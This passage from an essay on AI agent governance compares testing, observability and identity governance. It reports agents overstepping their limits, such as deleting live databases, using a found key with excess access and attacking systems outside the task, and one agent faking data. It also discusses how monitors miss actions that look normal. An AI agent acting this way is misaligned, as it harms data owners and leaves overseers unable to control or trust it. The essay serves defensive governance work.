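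Serious cases are also more likely to become public. Suppose agents wrongly delete 2,000 databases, and their owners quickly restore all but 100. If 1% of the restored cases and 40% of the other 100 become public, people will hear of 19 minor incidents and 40 serious ones. About two-thirds of the known cases will be serious, compared with 5% of all cases. Minor incidents sometimes become public too, as the Kiro outage did, but that took several employees speaking to a newspaper.

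Incident databases can add their own errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss" in its explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident, although Replit recovered the data. A researcher relying on such entries would overcount permanent losses.

Causes are the hardest part of an incident to establish, because several things usually go wrong together and companies often fix them all at once. Railway changed its deletion process, and Amazon added peer review and training. If neither has another such incident, nobody will know which change was responsible. KQED reported that Waymo's cars caused another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, but the cause may have been different, so this doesn't show that Waymo's remedies for power cuts failed.

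Experiments after an incident can help to separate the causes. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and ran it with and without the scaffold and instructions from its commercial coding agent. In preliminary results, adding the scaffold and instructions reduced such attacks to less than 1% of the original rate. Since both were added together, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

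## Identity governance, and the three approaches compared

Identity governance deals with problems such as excessive access. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database using a key that gave it far more access than its task required, and Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a role with overly broad permissions.

### From registration to removal

Companies already manage their employees' accounts this way, and most proposals for agents adapt the same software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains how this could work. South edited the paper, with dozens of contributors, for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online logins.

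A company starts by registering the agent, which gives it its own entry in the account directory. The entry can record the agent's model, version and abilities. Without its own entry, an agent often borrows an employee's login, and the rollback service's log would show that an engineer, rather than the agent, ordered the 2:47 a.m. rollback. Someone also has to vet each registration. MCP, the common format for tool calls, has allowed any program to register itself, which creates large numbers of clients that nobody can trace to a responsible person.

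The entry also names an owner. A draft extension to SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many services at once, would add a field for the owner to every agent's record. South recommends a procedure for transferring ownership, so that an agent doesn't depend on the account of one engineer who may leave.

The owner then delegates limited authority to the agent through a token, a small signed file that the agent presents with each request. Separate fields in the token identify the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, so the log can show both. The token also lists what the agent may do, such as rolling back production cluster 3. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, it should pass on a narrower token, perhaps one that only permits reading the cluster's logs.

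Tokens and keys should expire quickly. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of NIST, the US standards agency, explains that anyone who holds a permanent key can use it, and that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found the key it used in an unrelated file. A key that expired within minutes would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. A token that works only for its original holder, which existing standards already allow, would probably have been useless to the agent too.

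An agent making ten calls a second could make 3,000 calls before a five-minute token expires. South therefore suggests also limiting the number of operations each token allows. A token for one rollback stops working after one rollback, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

One component of a gateway intercepts each call before it reaches the tool, and another permits or denies the call based on the company's rules. The rules can take risk into account. For example, the rollback agent might be free to restart a test server at any time, while a request to roll back a second production cluster in one night would go to an engineer's phone for approval. The agent can continue with other work while it waits.

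If something goes wrong, the owner revokes the agent's credentials. When the company no longer needs the agent, it should delete the agent's identity from every connected service, because an attacker could otherwise exploit the old registration. Revocation is the least settled step because some tokens work without a check with the service that issued them. If the agent has already passed versions of its token with narrower permissions to other agents, cancelling the original may not disable those versions.

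### Permissions for unpredictable work

The hardest decision is what to put on the list of permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give a program only the access its task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle to an agent, "especially when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

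Most ordinary software makes a limited set of calls that its engineers can list. An agent that investigates faults might need the server logs one night and a network tool the next. A list of permissions that is too long lets the agent do unnecessary damage, but one that is too short can also cause mistakes. If the rollback agent had no permission to read the job schedule, a sensible security rule would have prevented it from discovering the batch job.

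The agent could ask a person whenever it needs something that isn't on the list, but the number of requests soon becomes a problem. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to the most effective campaigns. The agent might make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer money. An analyst who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack that sends repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop.

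South's alternative is to set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved campaigns, and let the agent act freely within them. An agent that runs a city's water supply might have to keep each reservoir between two levels and the pressure below a maximum.

Someone has to think of these limits, just as a tester has to think of test conditions. But a gateway can refuse every action that isn't on the list, including ones nobody thought of, while a test gives no protection against the cases it leaves out. However, the gateway also permits a listed action in circumstances nobody foresaw.

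### Guidance from governments

Booth and colleagues wrote their paper to plan a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, so it consists mainly of questions and possible topics. They propose to study permissions, including how companies can distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and change its authority when it gains new tools. They also ask how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intentions, and how to trace each action back to a person's approval. They want to track where an agent's data came from as well. The project would cover agents inside companies but not those from untrusted outside sources.

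The paper largely leaves out tests of behaviour. Its questions cover identity, login, authority, auditing and hidden malicious instructions, but not whether an agent uses its permissions sensibly in unfamiliar conditions. This is understandable for a cybersecurity project, but a company could follow such guidance closely and still never test its agent on a night with an unexpected batch job.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a submission to NIST from a little-known group, proposes requiring an agent to have certified results from behavioural safety tests before it can act in sensitive settings. This would give companies a strong reason to test, but a certificate could also make them overconfident about conditions the tests left out. The certificate would have to lapse when the owner changed the model or the scaffold, since Anthropic's coding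 agent got worse after changes that did not alter its model.

NIST's post gives more direct advice. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and sandboxing agents that run on employees' own computers. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but South argues that people can't approve every action an agent takes. A company subject to that law would therefore have to decide which actions a person should review.

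The American guidance is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for superintelligence), offers a summary of those comments and invites more, but lists no finished practice guide.

### What companies do in practice

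*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of working agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot.

In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct results). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials comparing two versions of the agent. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used people to check the agent's work, 52% used a judge model, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

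The teams made their agents reliable mainly by limiting what the agents could do. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had set in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agents investigate faults in computer services and write bug reports, but can't change the live system. Another team's agent proposes a repair and an engineer carries it out. Neither team's agents could have caused Patil's outage on their own.

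Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the research with gifts, and staff from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo were among the authors. The researchers present their results as evidence of how teams work, not as precise estimates of how common each practice is. The data is a year old, and agents may now work for longer between checks.

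Surveys by security companies report more alarming figures. In VentureBeat, Patil cites a report as showing that security and IT staff fully approve just 14.4% of agents before release. The report's publisher, Gravitee (2026), sells software for managing agents, and its press release omits this figure. Another vendor's blog post, MCPProxy's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026), explains that 14.4% is the share of organisations that had approved all their agents, although its title treats the figure as a share of agents.

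These readings have very different implications. Suppose 1,000 companies have ten agents each. If 144 companies fully approved all ten and the rest fully approved nine, 14.4% of companies would have fully approved every agent, but 91.4% of agents would be fully approved. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many agents lack approval.

It is also unclear who answered the question. Gravitee's press release describes a survey of 750 senior technology staff. IT Brief UK reports that 500 were in the United States and 250 in Britain, at organisations with more than 250 employees. But according to Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous site, these 750 people took part in a separate survey that supplied only some of the report's data, so the 14.4% may come from other respondents.

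The press release adds that 88% of firms had confirmed or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the previous year, and that 47% of agents were neither actively monitored nor secured. It describes these agents as at risk of "going rogue". But an unmonitored agent may be working well, and some suspected incidents were presumably false alarms.

Other surveys suggest that many companies haven't completed the basic steps of identity governance. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about and so couldn't register. The survey had 418 responses, and Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents through programming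 interfaces, while four in ten haven't worked out how those agents should log in. *AI governance gap*, which covers research by the vendor Cequence Security, reports that nearly all enterprises believe their agents have suitably narrow permissions, but only a third have checked.

Surveys give very different figures for how well companies can follow what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations can audit every agent action. *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (Radar Digital) covers a survey by another vendor, Salt Security, in which 12.5% could fully track their agents' actions and 17.5% could interrupt an agent automatically. The questions and respondents differed, and the fourfold gap between 49% and 12.5% suggests that such percentages depend heavily on both. The surveys are more consistent in indicating that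 controls fall short, as does *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers.

Several surveys also cover whether agents have exceeded their authority. In a survey by the analyst firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act beyond its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The chief executive of Zenity, which paid for another Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 professionals, said such violations were routine at nine in ten organisations. Depending on how they understood "scope", respondents might not have counted the rollback agent, because it used only the permissions its owner had given it.

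Buyers who want to know how an agent was tested depend on what its developer discloses. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers published plenty about their agents' abilities but little about safety and risk management. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and records information about evaluation, safety and control as well as abilities. These indexes measure disclosure, so a gap may mean that a developer ran no tests or kept the results private.

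### The argument over priorities

Patil argues that companies have concentrated on identity governance and observability and neglected the more basic question of whether an agent will behave as intended when conditions change. For example, the rollback agent could have had a registered identity, a named owner, a fresh token and complete traces. The gateway would still have permitted the rollback, and the log would have correctly recorded which agent caused the outage.

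Patil also doubts that conventional software tests fill the gap, because they rely on three assumptions that are unsafe for agents: the same input always produces the same output, a failure stays within one component, and a program that reports success has succeeded. Patil would therefore add chaos tests to the conventional ones, and accepts that identity governance and observability are legitimate concerns.

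The evidence supports part of this diagnosis. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, but the agent developers they surveyed did not neglect reliability in favour of governance. Asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability and robustness, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Security managers might have answered differently.

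A strong reply to Patil is that a permission limit works even in situations nobody foresaw, while a test covers only the changes its designers included. Suppose an agent looks after 20 clusters and may roll back only one an hour. If an unfamiliar job raises the anomaly score on all 20, an agent without that limit could take them all down in minutes. The limited agent will have affected three at most by the time an engineer arrives two hours later, even if nobody predicted the job or understood why the agent misread it. South makes the same argument for limits on the number of operations, which bound the damage even when revocation comes late.

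But the rollback agent needed the permission it misused. An agent that repairs faulty clusters must be able to roll them back, and the same permission lets it roll back a cluster that is only busy with a batch job. A reader commenting on the NIST post made the general point: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

This counter-reply is right about the first cluster but weaker about the other 19. The agent needed permission to roll back a cluster, but not necessarily without limit or approval. However, a limit also slows the repair of real faults. If a fault hits all 20 clusters, an agent that may repair one an hour needs most of a day to finish. An owner could remove the permission and have engineers carry out the repairs, as some of Pan's teams do, but then every real fault lasts until an engineer responds.

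The rules could also depend on circumstances. If the gateway had refused rollbacks while a scheduled job was running, it would have prevented the outage. But the person who writes that rule has already thought of the batch job, and could equally have tested for it. For situations nobody has thought of, the owner can limit the damage or try to make the agent better at recognising that they are unfamiliar. Tests are the main way to find out whether the agent has become better at this.

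| Approach | Question it answers | When it acts | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does the agent behave as intended in these conditions? | Before release and after changes | Conditions nobody included, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test | Strong that changed conditions alter behaviour, moderate that tests predict behaviour in use |
| Observability | What is the agent doing, and what has it done? | During a run if a monitor can block actions, otherwise afterwards | Wrong actions that look normal, and reasoning the model doesn't write down | Moderate, since detection rates range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the failure |
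| Identity governance | Whom does the agent act for, and what may it do? | At each tool call | Harmful use of a permission the agent needs | Strong that an enforced limit blocks a forbidden action, weak on how much harm it prevents overall |

### Estimating the yearly loss

A simple formula shows how the approaches can work together:

yearly loss = N × p × m × D.

N is the number of novel situations the agent meets in a year, p is the chance that it takes a wrong action in one of them, m is the chance that nobody catches the action in time, and D is the damage if nobody does. With invented figures of 40 situations, 5%, 50% and $100,000, the expected loss is

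40 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $100,000.

Testing mainly lowers p, because the owner can fix the faults it reveals. Observability mainly lowers m, and identity governance mainly lowers D. Halving any one of them saves $50,000, so an owner should begin with whichever is cheapest to halve. Halving all three reduces the loss to $12,500. An owner can also lower N by giving the agent narrower work, which is one effect of the fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found.

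The formula also shows how much the benefit of testing depends on what the tests cover. Suppose the owner tests 30% of the novel situations and makes repairs that cut the chance of a wrong action in those from 5% to 1%. If the repairs don't help in the other 70%, the overall chance falls only to 3.8%, and the yearly loss to $76,000. The loss falls further if the repairs do help there, as training on reworded tools helped a small agent cope with a reversed tool order.

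The benefit of a damage limit depends on how the losses are distributed. Suppose nine wrong actions in ten cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $910,000, for an average of $100,000. Limiting each loss to $200,000 reduces both the average and the yearly loss to $29,000. But if every wrong action costs $100,000, the same limit saves nothing. Patil's scenario is more like the second case, because a single permitted rollback caused the whole outage.

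### When the factors affect one another

Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Often they don't, because the situations that mislead an agent can also mislead its monitor. Suppose 20 of the 40 situations are obvious, with a 2% chance of a wrong action and a 20% chance that nobody catches it. The other 20 are subtle, with chances of 8% and 80%. The averages are still 5% and 50%, but the expected loss is

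(20 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.08 × 0.8) × $100,000 = $136,000.

The subtle situations account for 94% of it. An anomaly score that looks ordinary but has an unusual cause belongs in this group.

Damage also depends on how quickly someone notices. If an engineer had reversed the rollback after ten minutes, the outage would have been much shorter than four hours. So better monitoring can lower D as well as m, though it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

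A measure that improves one factor can make another worse. Tighter permissions produce more requests for approval, and a reviewer who catches 90% of wrong actions among five requests a day might catch only 30% among 200. Good test results can also lead an owner to give an agent wider permissions, and if p halves while D doubles, the expected loss stays the same.

A permission limit can itself put an agent in an unfamiliar situation, as the credential mismatch did to the PocketOS agent. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may exploit weaknesses or use forgotten credentials to gain more access. An owner who tightens permissions should therefore test what the agent does when a tool rejects its request.

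Novel situations may also arrive together, as they did in San Francisco's blackout, when Waymo's cars overloaded the staff who answer their requests. In the formula, N and m rose together. Two companies with the same expected yearly loss can face very different risks, because one may lose $100,000 every year and the other $10 million once a century, a loss that might put a small company out of business.

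Some of these connections help the owner. South points out that services often log an agent's actions as if its user had performed them. Giving each agent its own identity makes its traces much easier to follow, and an engineer can turn a failure in those traces into a new test. The traces also show which permissions the agent uses. If it has used only six of its 40 permissions in three months, the owner can consider removing the other 34. But three months of records might not include an emergency in which the agent needs one of them, so the owner should test the agent in rare situations before removing any.
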